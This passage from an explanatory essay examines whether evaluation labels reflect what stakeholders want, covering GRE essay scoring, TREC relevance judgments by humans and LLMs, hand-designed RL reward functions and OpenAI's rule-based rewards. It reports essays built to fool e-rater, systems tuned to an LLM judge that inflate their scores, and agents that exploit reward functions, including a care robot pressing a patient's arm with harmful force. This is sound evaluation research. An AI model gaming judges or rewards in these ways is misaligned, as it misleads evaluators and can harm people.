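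| Grades in major subject | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The two coursework rows cover the same papers. Trained essay readers' marks for these papers correlated at 0.38 with the human scores on the GRE essays, while professors' marks correlated at only 0.16. Professors grade on different scales and give credit for knowing the subject, which would lower the correlation even if the GRE readers were excellent judges of writing. But trained readers also share ideas about good writing with the people who mark the GRE, and professors may not. The GRE readers' advantage over e-rater also shrinks, from 0.14 when trained readers mark the coursework to 0.04 when professors do, and the 0.04 advantage is too small to be statistically reliable in this sample.

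Low correlations can have causes other than a poor test. The coursework marks had a reliability of 0.57, and correcting for this raises the correlations of 0.38 and 0.24 to about 0.50 and 0.32. ETS's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT® Scores*, updated in 2024, adds that correlations fall when two measures differ in kind. Its example is the speaking section, which universities use to screen foreign teaching assistants. Scores correlated at 0.78 with a simulated teaching test scored only on language. The correlation was 0.44 with real classroom sessions, where the judges also considered lecturing skill and knowledge of American classrooms. The samples were small (84 and 23 people), but one would expect a drop if the test measures English and not teaching.

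This makes weak correlations hard to interpret. A test maker can often attribute them to a noisy or overly broad criterion, and may be right. That explanation is more convincing when someone has measured the criterion's reliability, as Powers and colleagues did, or predicted the order of the correlations in advance.

### Estimating validity from three sources

With three measures of the same quality, it is possible to estimate how good each one is without knowing the truth. Put each measure on a scale with a variance of 1, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the correlations of the three sources with the true quality T. Each source is then vT plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to T and to one another, any two sources correlate only because both reflect T:

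r₁₂ = v₁v₂, r₁₃ = v₁v₃, r₂₃ = v₂v₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = v₁²

Suppose trained readers have a true validity of 0.8, a scoring program 0.6 and an instructor 0.5. The correlations are then 0.48 between readers and program, 0.40 between readers and instructor, and 0.30 between program and instructor. For the readers, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, and the square root is 0.8, which matches their assumed validity.

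If the readers and the program both reward length for its own sake, so that their errors correlate at 0.5, their agreement rises from 0.48 to 0.72, while the other two correlations stay the same.

| Source | True validity | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when readers and program share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Program | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Instructor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

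The shared error makes the readers look almost perfect and the program look better than it is. It also makes the instructor, the only one of the three with independent errors, look worse, so someone who used these estimates to decide whose judgment to trust would trust the instructor less.

The GRE figures show how this can go wrong with real data. Readers and e-rater correlated at 0.74. When the third source is coursework marked by trained readers, which correlated at 0.38 with the readers' scores and 0.24 with e-rater's, the readers' squared validity comes out at 0.74 × 0.38 / 0.24 = 1.17. This is impossible, because a squared correlation cannot exceed 1. Shared error could explain the result, since the readers and e-rater scored the same essays, and trained readers marked both the essays and the coursework. Chance could also explain it. If e-rater's correlation with coursework had been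 0.29 instead of 0.24, the estimate would have been 0.97, and a sampling error of that size is not unusual with about 800 students.

Using the other indicators as the third source is inconclusive, because the estimates range from 0.58 with writing accomplishments to 1.26 with self-comparison, and four of the nine are above 1. The professors' marks give 0.99, which would mean the readers judge writing almost perfectly, even though their scores correlate with those marks at only 0.16.

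The estimates run so high because the formula assumes that r₁₂ equals v₁v₂. The estimated validities of readers and e-rater therefore always multiply to 0.74, and the third source only determines how the 0.74 is divided between them. If a rubric and its author's labels are two of the three sources, the formula attributes all of their agreement to validity, and a third source can reveal a bias they share only by producing an impossible result.

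A better design replaces the author's labels with a second outside source, so that only one of the three sources reflects the author's perspective. The two outside sources also need to have independent errors. Self-reported grades and self-rated success would be a poor pair, because a student who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other. T is only what all three sources have in common, so if readers, professors and employers all prefer the prose of students from expensive schools, the estimate of writing ability will include that preference.

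### Essays written to fool the program

In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writing experts tried to make e-rater and human readers disagree. The researchers told the experts which features the program used and asked each for one essay that would score too high and another that would score too low. Blood reports that 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high got higher scores from e-rater than from human readers, while only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low got lower ones. The largest gap was for an essay by a computational linguist, who had pasted in the same paragraph 37 times.

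Later, fooling e-rater no longer required an expert. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) discusses a program that generates grammatical nonsense on a given topic and has received high scores from e-rater.

Any trained reader could tell that these essays were bad, without an outside criterion. The program had learned features that accompany good writing when students are trying to write well, but those features stopped indicating quality once someone aimed at them directly. A program can have this weakness and still agree closely with raters on ordinary essays. However, Blood notes that critics had not shown that students or teachers change their behaviour to suit the program.

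In 2001, ETS's researchers concluded only that e-rater should not be the sole scorer in high-stakes tests. Powers, Burstein and colleagues reported in a 2014 chapter that later versions flag essays of this kind. Flags work best against tricks that someone has already thought of. ETS's broader defence is to combine e-rater with a human reader, who can judge content and notice nonsense. In a presentation to graduate schools, ETS (2009) listed coaching and the inability to measure content and meaning among the risks of using automated scoring alone.

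In the GRE data, one reader's marks correlated at 0.31 with the marks trained readers gave to coursework. Adding e-rater raised this to 0.33, while adding a second reader instead raised it to 0.38. For grades in writing courses, e-rater did nearly as well as the second reader, raising the correlation from 0.29 to 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the reader. So in these data, how well e-rater substitutes for a second reader depends on whether the comparison is with trained readers' marks or course instructors' grades.

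Developers also object to treating human marks as the standard. Readers get tired and their standards drift, and ETS has acknowledged that little published research examines how they think as they mark. This is a fair argument against returning to human marking alone, but ETS concedes that it also weakens the case for e-rater, which was trained on those marks.

### Language models as essay scorers

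E-rater's critics complained that it counted features and could not follow an argument. That complaint applies much less to large language models, which can respond to what an essay argues and explain their marks. But the objection to relying on agreement is as strong as before, because a model prompted with a scoring guide and readers trained on the same guide share the guide's omissions. The experiment by Song, Zheng and Xu with common headings suggests that the guide itself can produce much of the agreement.

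The older evidence from outside the test also doesn't automatically apply to the current task. Weigle's results concern e-rater's scores on a TOEFL task that ETS replaced in 2023. To support the new task, ETS cites a comparison of essays by 242 people who took both, which found similar grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. The comparison relied on automated measures of the text, so it is evidence that the two tasks elicit similar prose. To find out whether a language model's marks on the new task predict how students write in their courses, a university would have to collect the coursework and have someone other than the test's readers grade it.

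## Search evaluation: when the author of the question is the right judge

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s, compares search engines on questions that its own assessors write. Usually the assessor who wrote a question also decides which documents answer it. As in the housing lawyer's test, one person sets the task and supplies the reference labels. But the assessor has a much better claim to be the judge than the lawyer does, because the assessor is judging whether a search found what they wanted.

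### From an information need to a ranking of search engines

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), by Ian Soboroff of NIST, explains that a TREC topic describes an information need at length instead of giving a short query. *Test Collections*, a university lecture, describes TREC's original task. Assessors write 50 topics. Universities and companies run their search systems on them and send NIST the top 1,000 documents for each topic. NIST pools the first 100 from every submission, and an assessor marks each pooled document as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Each system gets a score on each topic, such as the share of its first ten results that are relevant, and its average over all topics determines its rank.

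The argument for letting authors judge search results is that they know what they were looking for. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had people label results for queries that others had typed, including "dog day afternoon meaning". The annotators could not tell whether the searcher wanted the meaning of the phrase or of the film with that title. Expertise does not settle this, since film critics could all agree and still be wrong. The searcher can't be mistaken about which meaning they wanted, whereas MYCIN's specialists could be mistaken about whether penicillin was enough.

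In the model of shared bias, B is the gap between the labeller's view and the value to stakeholders. When the labeller is the only stakeholder, B is zero by definition, and the only error in the labels is noise. A search engine's agreement with the labels then understates how well it serves that person.

Real assessors fall somewhat short of this ideal. They write topics as part of a job, so the need may be partly invented. They can also contradict their own judgments, a problem that Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin investigated in *Relatively Relevant*. TREC's organisers also define relevance for them. According to NIST's *Data*, a document is relevant if the assessor would use any piece of it, however small, in a report on the subject. Assessors therefore have to mark passing mentions as relevant, even if they would rather have one good page.

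### What happens when someone else judges

If only the author of a question can judge which documents are relevant, a test collection might be useless to everyone else. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether changing the assessor would change which systems ranked higher. For each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents that the first had judged, with NIST using 14 assessors in all. Choosing one of the three sets of labels for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible complete sets, and Voorhees ranked the systems under a sample of them.

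The assessors disagreed a great deal. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant, and found values around 0.4. If two assessors each mark 100 documents relevant, an overlap of 0.4 means they have only about 57 in common.

The rankings hardly moved. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. If d is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders, then

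τ = 1 − 2d

so identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones a τ of about 0. Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, report that Voorhees's values ran from 0.89 to 0.95, including a comparison between NIST's assessors and a team at the University of Waterloo. At most about one pair of systems in eighteen changed places.

Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had found the same pattern in one of the earliest studies of the question, and suggested two reasons for it. Assessors disagree mainly about borderline documents, and an evaluation averages over many queries. The effect of averaging is easy to work out. Suppose that engine A beats engine B by δ under the authors' labels, and that a new assessor changes the gap on topic q by ε_q. Over m topics the gap becomes

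δ + (1/m) Σ ε_q

A uniformly stricter assessor lowers both engines' scores and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. If the remaining changes in the gap are independent across topics, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, their average over m topics has a standard deviation of σ/√m. If engine A leads engine B by δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.14, a new assessor would put B ahead about 36 per cent of the time on a single topic, but less than 1 per cent of the time over 49 topics.

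This only works if the changes cancel out. If the new assessors share a habit that favours B by 0.06 on the average topic, B will tend to come out ahead, and adding topics makes the wrong result more certain. Palotti and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff put systematic errors into a set of TREC labels, and the rankings changed substantially.

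Stable rankings are also more useful for choosing between finished systems than for training one. The choice requires only the order of the systems' averages, but a system trained on individual labels is also trained on the disagreements in them.

### Experts, non-experts and anonymous searchers

People who write search topics are usually also experts in the task. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) separated the two by comparing three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were neither topic writers nor experts. The groups often disagreed about individual documents. Silver labels ranked the systems almost as gold labels did, but bronze labels changed the order noticeably. Bailey and colleagues described the differences as small but consistent, and concluded that bronze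 judges may not be able to replace experts.

Palotti and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a collection of health searches that paid medical students had originally labelled. Unpaid medical students relabelled many of the documents in class, and laypeople from the researchers' own laboratories did the same. Parry and colleagues had eight academics relabel a 2019 TREC collection with 43 short queries and no description of what the searcher wanted. The table shows how closely rankings under the new labels matched those under the old ones, with a range where a study used several measures of search quality.

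| Original judge → replacement | τ | Pairs of systems in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| TREC assessor → another assessor (Voorhees) | 0.89–0.95 | 3–6% |
| Topic author → another expert (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.94–0.96 | 2–3% |
| Topic author → non-expert (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.66–0.73 | 14–17% |
| Paid medical student → another paid student (Palotti and colleagues) | 0.90–0.96 | 2–5% |
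| Paid medical student → unpaid student (Palotti and colleagues) | 0.64–0.81 | 10–18% |
| Paid medical student → layperson (Palotti and colleagues) | 0.67–0.75 | 13–17% |
| Paid medical student → random labels (Palotti and colleagues) | 0.32–0.60 | 20–34% |
| TREC assessor → academics (Parry and colleagues) | 0.88–0.90 | 5–6% |

In the health results, only 13 of the 66 queries had labels from two paid students, so swapping those labels could not have changed the ranking much. For mean average precision, the unpaid students' labels reached a τ of 0.64 and random labels reached 0.60, so a τ of 0.6 can mean very little.

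The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, while the paid students judged whether it supported the right diagnosis for the case behind the query. This difference affects every topic in a similar direction, so averaging does not remove it.

The queries in the 2019 collection came from the logs of the Bing search engine, so nobody could consult the people who wrote them. One query about a speech disorder was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". One annotator imagined someone worried about a sibling's future, while another imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and rejected nearly every document. The overall ranking of systems held up despite such differences, but some systems built on large language models dropped under the new labels. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one fixed set of labels had fitted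 systems to its assessors' opinions. They also scored the new annotators' labels against the official ones, as if the new labels were a search engine's ranking. The annotators scored about 0.81 out of 1, and the best systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Above the annotators' score, further gains may only mean a closer match to one person's reading of the query.

### Labels from language models

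Human labels are expensive. A typical TREC task takes six trained contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. A language model can label the same documents almost at once. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Microsoft already does this for Bing with OpenAI's models. With cheaper labels, evaluators can test more kinds of search on more topics, and test them more often.

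The evidence that these labels work is substantial. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises a study by Thomas and colleagues in which a model labelled documents about as well as TREC's assessors and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues built an open version of the method, Umbrela, and found that it ranked systems much as human judges did. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports τ values of 0.8 and higher for these comparisons. In the table above, 0.8 falls between Bailey and colleagues' values for a change of expert and those for a change from author to non-expert.

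The agreement is less complete than the headline figures suggest. On Brazilian Portuguese collections, model labels gave similar rankings on some measures but not on precision or recall in the first ten results. *LLMs as Assessors* also cites an objection that models miss fine distinctions of relevance that people make. A good ranking can also come from poor labels. Dietz and colleagues cite research on dialogue systems in which two methods ranked the systems identically, although their agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12 on one measure.

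Soboroff objects that a model that writes the answer key becomes a ceiling on performance. If a better search engine finds a relevant document that the model fails to recognise, the engine loses points. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) says researchers still disagree over whether model labels can serve as ground truth, and some report accuracy equal to or above that of human annotators.

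*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) adapts a ranking model to each topic because ideas of relevance differ so much between topics and assessors. The classifier learns what counts as relevant for a topic from the assessor's judgments, so more of the authority stays with the assessor.

### When the judge is also part of the search engine

An LLM judge makes the same kinds of errors on every topic, so they won't average out. This need not change the ranking of systems if the errors help or hurt all of them about equally. Dietz and colleagues are concerned with cases where the errors affect systems unequally because some systems contain the judge or something like it, which they call circularity. A developer might use the judge to reorder search results or choose training data, or might build on a model from the same family with a similar prompt.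 In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz compares this to declaring the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, to be the relevant documents, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the 60 best submissions to a 2024 TREC task. The original submissions ranked similarly under Umbrela's labels and human labels. The researchers then reordered each submission's results by Umbrela's labels and scored them again with both sets of labels.

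| | Original submissions | After reordering by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| τ between Umbrela's ranking and the human one | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems in a different order | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 reordered systems, τ fell to 0.44. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

Reordering also improved the search results according to the human judges. Umbrela's labels contain both real information about relevance and errors, and a system that follows them picks up both. The information raises the system's scores from Umbrela and from human judges, but the errors raise only its scores from Umbrela.

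The experiment is close to a worst case, since the systems received the same labels that later scored them. A system built on a different model would gain less. Part of the fall in τ may also have occurred because reordering made the systems more alike in quality, and small errors can easily change the order of nearly equal systems. But that would not explain scores of 0.95 for results that people rated around 0.7. One real submission that included an LLM judge showed a similar gap, scoring 0.81 with Umbrela's labels and 0.63 with human labels.

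Dietz expects the problem to grow because the technique works. Researchers find that a judge agrees with people on today's systems and declare it reliable. Developers then build it into their products, for good reason, and the next generation of systems differs from the kind the researchers tested it on.

### Conditions for trusting the judge

Dietz gives four conditions for trusting an LLM judge:

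- The judge must be independent of the systems it scores, with no common model family, prompts or training signal.
- It should answer narrow questions that a person can inspect, such as the items of a rubric, instead of giving one overall verdict.
- The evaluation should rest on material written by people that a model can't guess from the query, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain.
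- People must keep checking the judge against fresh human labels on current systems.

An evaluator can arrange the last three, but the first depends on what every other developer has built. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote of several models, excluding any related to the system under test. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* expresses doubt about such measures, because a developer can copy anything an evaluator automates. For example, if the evaluator uses a panel of five models, the developer can train against the same five.

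Dietz's answer is to use human judgment, which a developer can't build into a system in the same way. Parry and colleagues' results suggest that this is truer of new human judgments than of old ones, since developers can also tune their systems to a fixed set of human labels. Dietz and colleagues therefore propose an annual competition with new topics and new labels. Some teams would enter search systems, others would enter LLM judges, and a third group would alter documents to try to fool both.

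The human labels must also be independent. People who see a model's verdict first tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong. Dietz and colleagues recommend planting false labels to see whether annotators notice. They accept LLM labels in research papers if someone has recently validated them against real users' judgments and the researchers have ruled out leaks into the systems and measured the judge's known biases.

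They also describe a case where an LLM-built test seemed to work without human labels. The design company Canva wanted to improve search over users' own files, but privacy rules kept developers from looking at the files or the queries. Canva had a model invent a file, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query from a user looking for the first file again. The right answer was known from the start, so nobody had to judge relevance. The search system contained no language model, and Canva used statistics about real use to shape the invented files and queries. It then ran experiments with real users, which could have exposed improvements that existed only in the invented data.

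### Judging for oneself and for other people

Even a topic's author may be searching on someone else's behalf. The collection in Bailey and colleagues' study came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues explain in *The CSIRO Enterprise Search Test Collection* that its search tasks reflected the work of science communicators, employees who handle the agency's information for the public. Balog, Soboroff and colleagues (2008) report in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* that they worked on the following year's topics with staff who answer the public's emails and phone calls.

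A communicator is the right judge of what helps a communicator do the job. Communicators also have experience with what helps the people who phone them, but they don't have the final say on that. The close agreement between gold and silver judges doesn't show whether a result helps the caller either. Two experts in the same task may agree because they both understand the public well, or because they share the same idea of what the public ought to read.

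The health collection shows how uncertain such second-hand judgments can be. Laypeople wrote the queries after seeing pictures or videos of symptoms. Medical students then estimated how easily a patient would understand each page, which a patient could have reported directly, on a scale from 0 (very difficult) to 3 (very easy). On four queries that two paid students both labelled, their average relevance ratings were close, at 0.38 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. For understandability, one student's average was 2.36 and the other's was 1.20.

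Patients are less able than doctors to judge whether an answer is true. One of the queries was "dry red and scaly feet in children", and the condition behind it was ringworm. A parent who types that can say what they wanted to know and whether a page was clear and dealt with their worry, but may be satisfied with a page that names the wrong disease.

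## Hand-written reward functions: do they match their designers' own preferences?

Engineers who train robots and self-driving cars often write the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour, by hand. Many published reward functions don't match their designers' own preferences. Designers know best what they meant, so this comparison is a fair test of whether the formula captures their intent. It doesn't test whether the formula reflects what passengers or pedestrians want, which is a harder standard to meet.

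### From a weighted sum to a ranking of journeys

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in small time steps, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to act in ways that increase the total. To write a reward function, a designer usually picks a few measurable features and gives each a weight. The researchers who introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used this one:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

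Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres since the last step, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane.

The learning algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole journey, or trajectory:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

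The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty 50 seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its undiscounted value. The trajectory with the higher return ranks first, so a designer who sets five weights also ranks every possible pair of trajectories, including many they never considered.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, calculated some of these returns for a one-kilometre route, without discounting. Under CARLA's formula, a safe arrival earns 1,003 and a parked car earns 0. A car that drives well and then crashes halfway earns 501. It gets 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the crash.

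### An audit of driving rewards

CARLA's formula was part of a wider audit by Knox and colleagues, who reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between crashing halfway and staying parked, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

A safe arrival still earns more than a crash under CARLA's formula, so a perfect driver would arrive safely. The error doesn't mean that the formulas taught cars to crash, but it matters for a car that can't yet drive reliably, because CARLA's formula favours setting out however likely a crash is.

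The two formulas that passed did badly on a follow-up test, which asked how much risk of a crash they would tolerate. One came from a paper on crossing intersections, where a successful crossing earned 0.8, waiting until time ran out earned −1, and a crash earned −10.1. If p is the chance of crossing safely, going and waiting have the same expected return when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.83. The formula therefore favours going even when one attempt in seven ends in a crash. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that.

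One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but six of the other eight still fail. A light crash penalty can also be deliberate, since a heavy one may teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They presumed, without asking anyone, that any suitable group of stakeholders would prefer a parked car to a crashed one. It's hard to imagine the designers, their passengers or the pedestrians disagreeing. Independent labels would have added nothing, and the designers could have found the error themselves with a page of arithmetic.

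Knox and colleagues also tried the test on their own idea of rewarding a taxi's progress by the share of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest would both average 0.5. For their own commutes, they would much rather have the one that cancels, so the feature did not express what they meant.

Their finding that all ten formulas left out something important depends more on expert opinion, because they checked the formulas against their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. Cyclists or people living on a busy road might write a different list.

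### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their weights. All eight had trained a car, watched how it drove, adjusted the formula and tried again until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way.

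A designer who adjusts a reward function by trial and error compares the result with their own preferences, much as Cohen and Axline corrected MYCIN until they liked its advice. But the designer is judging the behaviour of one trained system, which depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward function. The designer can accept a bad reward function because the algorithm never found the behaviour that would have scored highest.

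To see how often this happens, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

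Even in this simple game, 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward function whose best strategy was not the one they intended. 68 per cent also overfitted their rewards, meaning that the rewards worked less well with algorithms or settings other than their own.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to experts scoring each situation by how good it looked, even though the algorithm adds the scores up. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number is sensible on its own, but without discounting, an agent that stands at the water and drinks for 200 steps earns about 100. An agent that plays well is fed for about 96 steps, and if it is thirsty for half of the other 104, it earns 96 + 26 − 52 = 70. Starving by the water therefore scores higher than playing well, and the designer would notice this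 mistake at once if asked to compare the two games.

Discounting makes the effect of a formula even harder to predict. Booth and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions by computer and found that changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm could completely change which ones worked best.

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises the code. In tests with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the human raters, two of the paper's authors, found all nine unnatural. A script that made the humanoid hop along facing backwards scored about as well.

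### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Designers can also test a formula before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose asking a person to compare pairs of trajectories, computing the returns of the same trajectories, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

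(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts concordant pairs, which the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q counts discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives 1 point for each tenth of the route and takes away 1 point for a crash. A passenger compares five pairs:

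| Passenger prefers | To | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving, with gentle braking | Crashing halfway | 10 and 4 | Concordant |
| Arriving, with gentle braking | Staying parked | 10 and 0 | Concordant |
| Staying parked | Crashing on setting out | 0 and −1 | Concordant |
| Staying parked | Crashing halfway | 0 and 4 | Discordant |
| Arriving, with gentle braking | Arriving, with late braking | 10 and 10 | Tied in the reward only |

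With P = 3, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, the coefficient is 2/√(5 × 4) = 0.45. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 6 lowers the return for crashing halfway to −1, which makes the discordant pair concordant and increases the coefficient to 4/√20 = 0.89. Changing the weights cannot break the remaining tie, because the formula has no feature for braking. Adding a small penalty for late braking would bring the coefficient to 1.

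The coefficient stays the same when a designer changes a formula without changing its ranking, for example by doubling every reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it also stays the same when designers add one kind of hint to speed up learning. The hint is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ rates each state, perhaps by how close it is to the destination. Over an endless journey, each step's hint cancels part of the one before, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Journeys with the same start all change by the same amount, so they keep their order.

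### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw two reward functions at a time, along with a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and had to choose which function better matched the expert's preferences. With only the functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95 per cent with a chart comparing the rankings.

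The study used no actual expert. The researchers generated the ranking from the number of steps on which the agent was fed, and they used the same number to decide which agents were better. The study is therefore good evidence that practitioners can use the coefficient when the ranking it uses is right, but it could not test what happens when an expert's view differs from what stakeholders want.

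A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task and used human judgments. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should touch down on a pad. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

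The expert this time was one of the paper's authors, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Even on this person's terms, a high coefficient did not guarantee success. One participant's formula scored 0.68 and its agents never landed on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and its agents always did. The three formulas with the highest coefficients, from 0.75 to 0.81, had success rates of 60 to 100 per cent. The coefficient measures how many pairs are in the right order but not the size of the gaps between returns, which can affect how well an agent learns.

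Because tuning by hand took dozens of attempts, the researchers also had a computer learn the weights from the comparisons. Counting pairs gives an algorithm no sense of whether a small change in the weights is an improvement, so they replaced the count with a smooth approximation called Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The tanh function turns the difference in returns into a number between −1 and 1, and a larger α makes it behave more like a simple count. In Lunar Lander, the learned weights gave a 70 per cent success rate, against 50 per cent for the usual training method, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

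The researchers also used Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with one set of rankings that favoured aggressive driving and another that favoured timid driving. The aggressive rankings produced a collision penalty near zero, and the timid ones produced a penalty almost five times the game's default. Soft-TAC can fit either set of rankings, but it can't show which driving style other drivers would prefer. Once a reward function has been fitted to a set of rankings, its agreement with them is no longer an independent test.

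### Whose rankings, and of which journeys

Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient by the preferences of a "human stakeholder", but the person in both studies is a domain expert. The choice of person affects the coefficient even in the five-pair example. A designer may regard gentle and late braking as equally good, since both cars arrive safely. That pair is then tied in both rankings and drops out of the formula, so the same reward function, with the heavier crash penalty, has a coefficient of 1 for the designer and 0.89 for the passenger.

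The designer's perfect score shows that the weights express the designer's view. Learning about stakeholder intent requires collecting rankings from passengers, residents and others the car affects. Knox and colleagues observe that late braking can frighten passengers even when the driver has seen the hazard. Passengers know best whether late braking frightens them, but they may be poor judges of whether it raises the risk of a crash. Their interests can also conflict with those of residents, who may prefer that the car take a slower route. Calculating a separate coefficient for each group would reveal such a conflict, which an average could hide.

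The coefficient covers only the trajectories the ranker sees. If the passenger had judged just the first three pairs in the table, the original formula would have scored a perfect 1 despite ranking a crash above staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, they found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200. The larger set came from the same kinds of partly trained agents, so this shows that 12 trajectories are a reasonable sample of those agents' behaviour, but a fully trained agent may do something that none of them did.

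Video can also leave out what matters most to the person affected. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A real patient would have felt this immediately, but someone ranking video clips would need a reading from a force sensor. When raters watched clips of such care tasks, their judgments of whether the robot had succeeded had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's, compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks such as pressing a button.

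## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: one team writes the rules and labels the tests

Rule-based rewards train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The OpenAI team wrote the rules, labelled the examples used to check them and judged many of the final results. Many of its tests therefore resemble a designer checking a reward function against their own preferences.

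### From a policy to a reward

Developers often teach chatbots safe behaviour by training them on annotators' choices between answers. Mu and colleagues found that annotators without precise instructions may fall back on their own preferences. Some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often means collecting labels again, whereas a team can edit a rule quickly.

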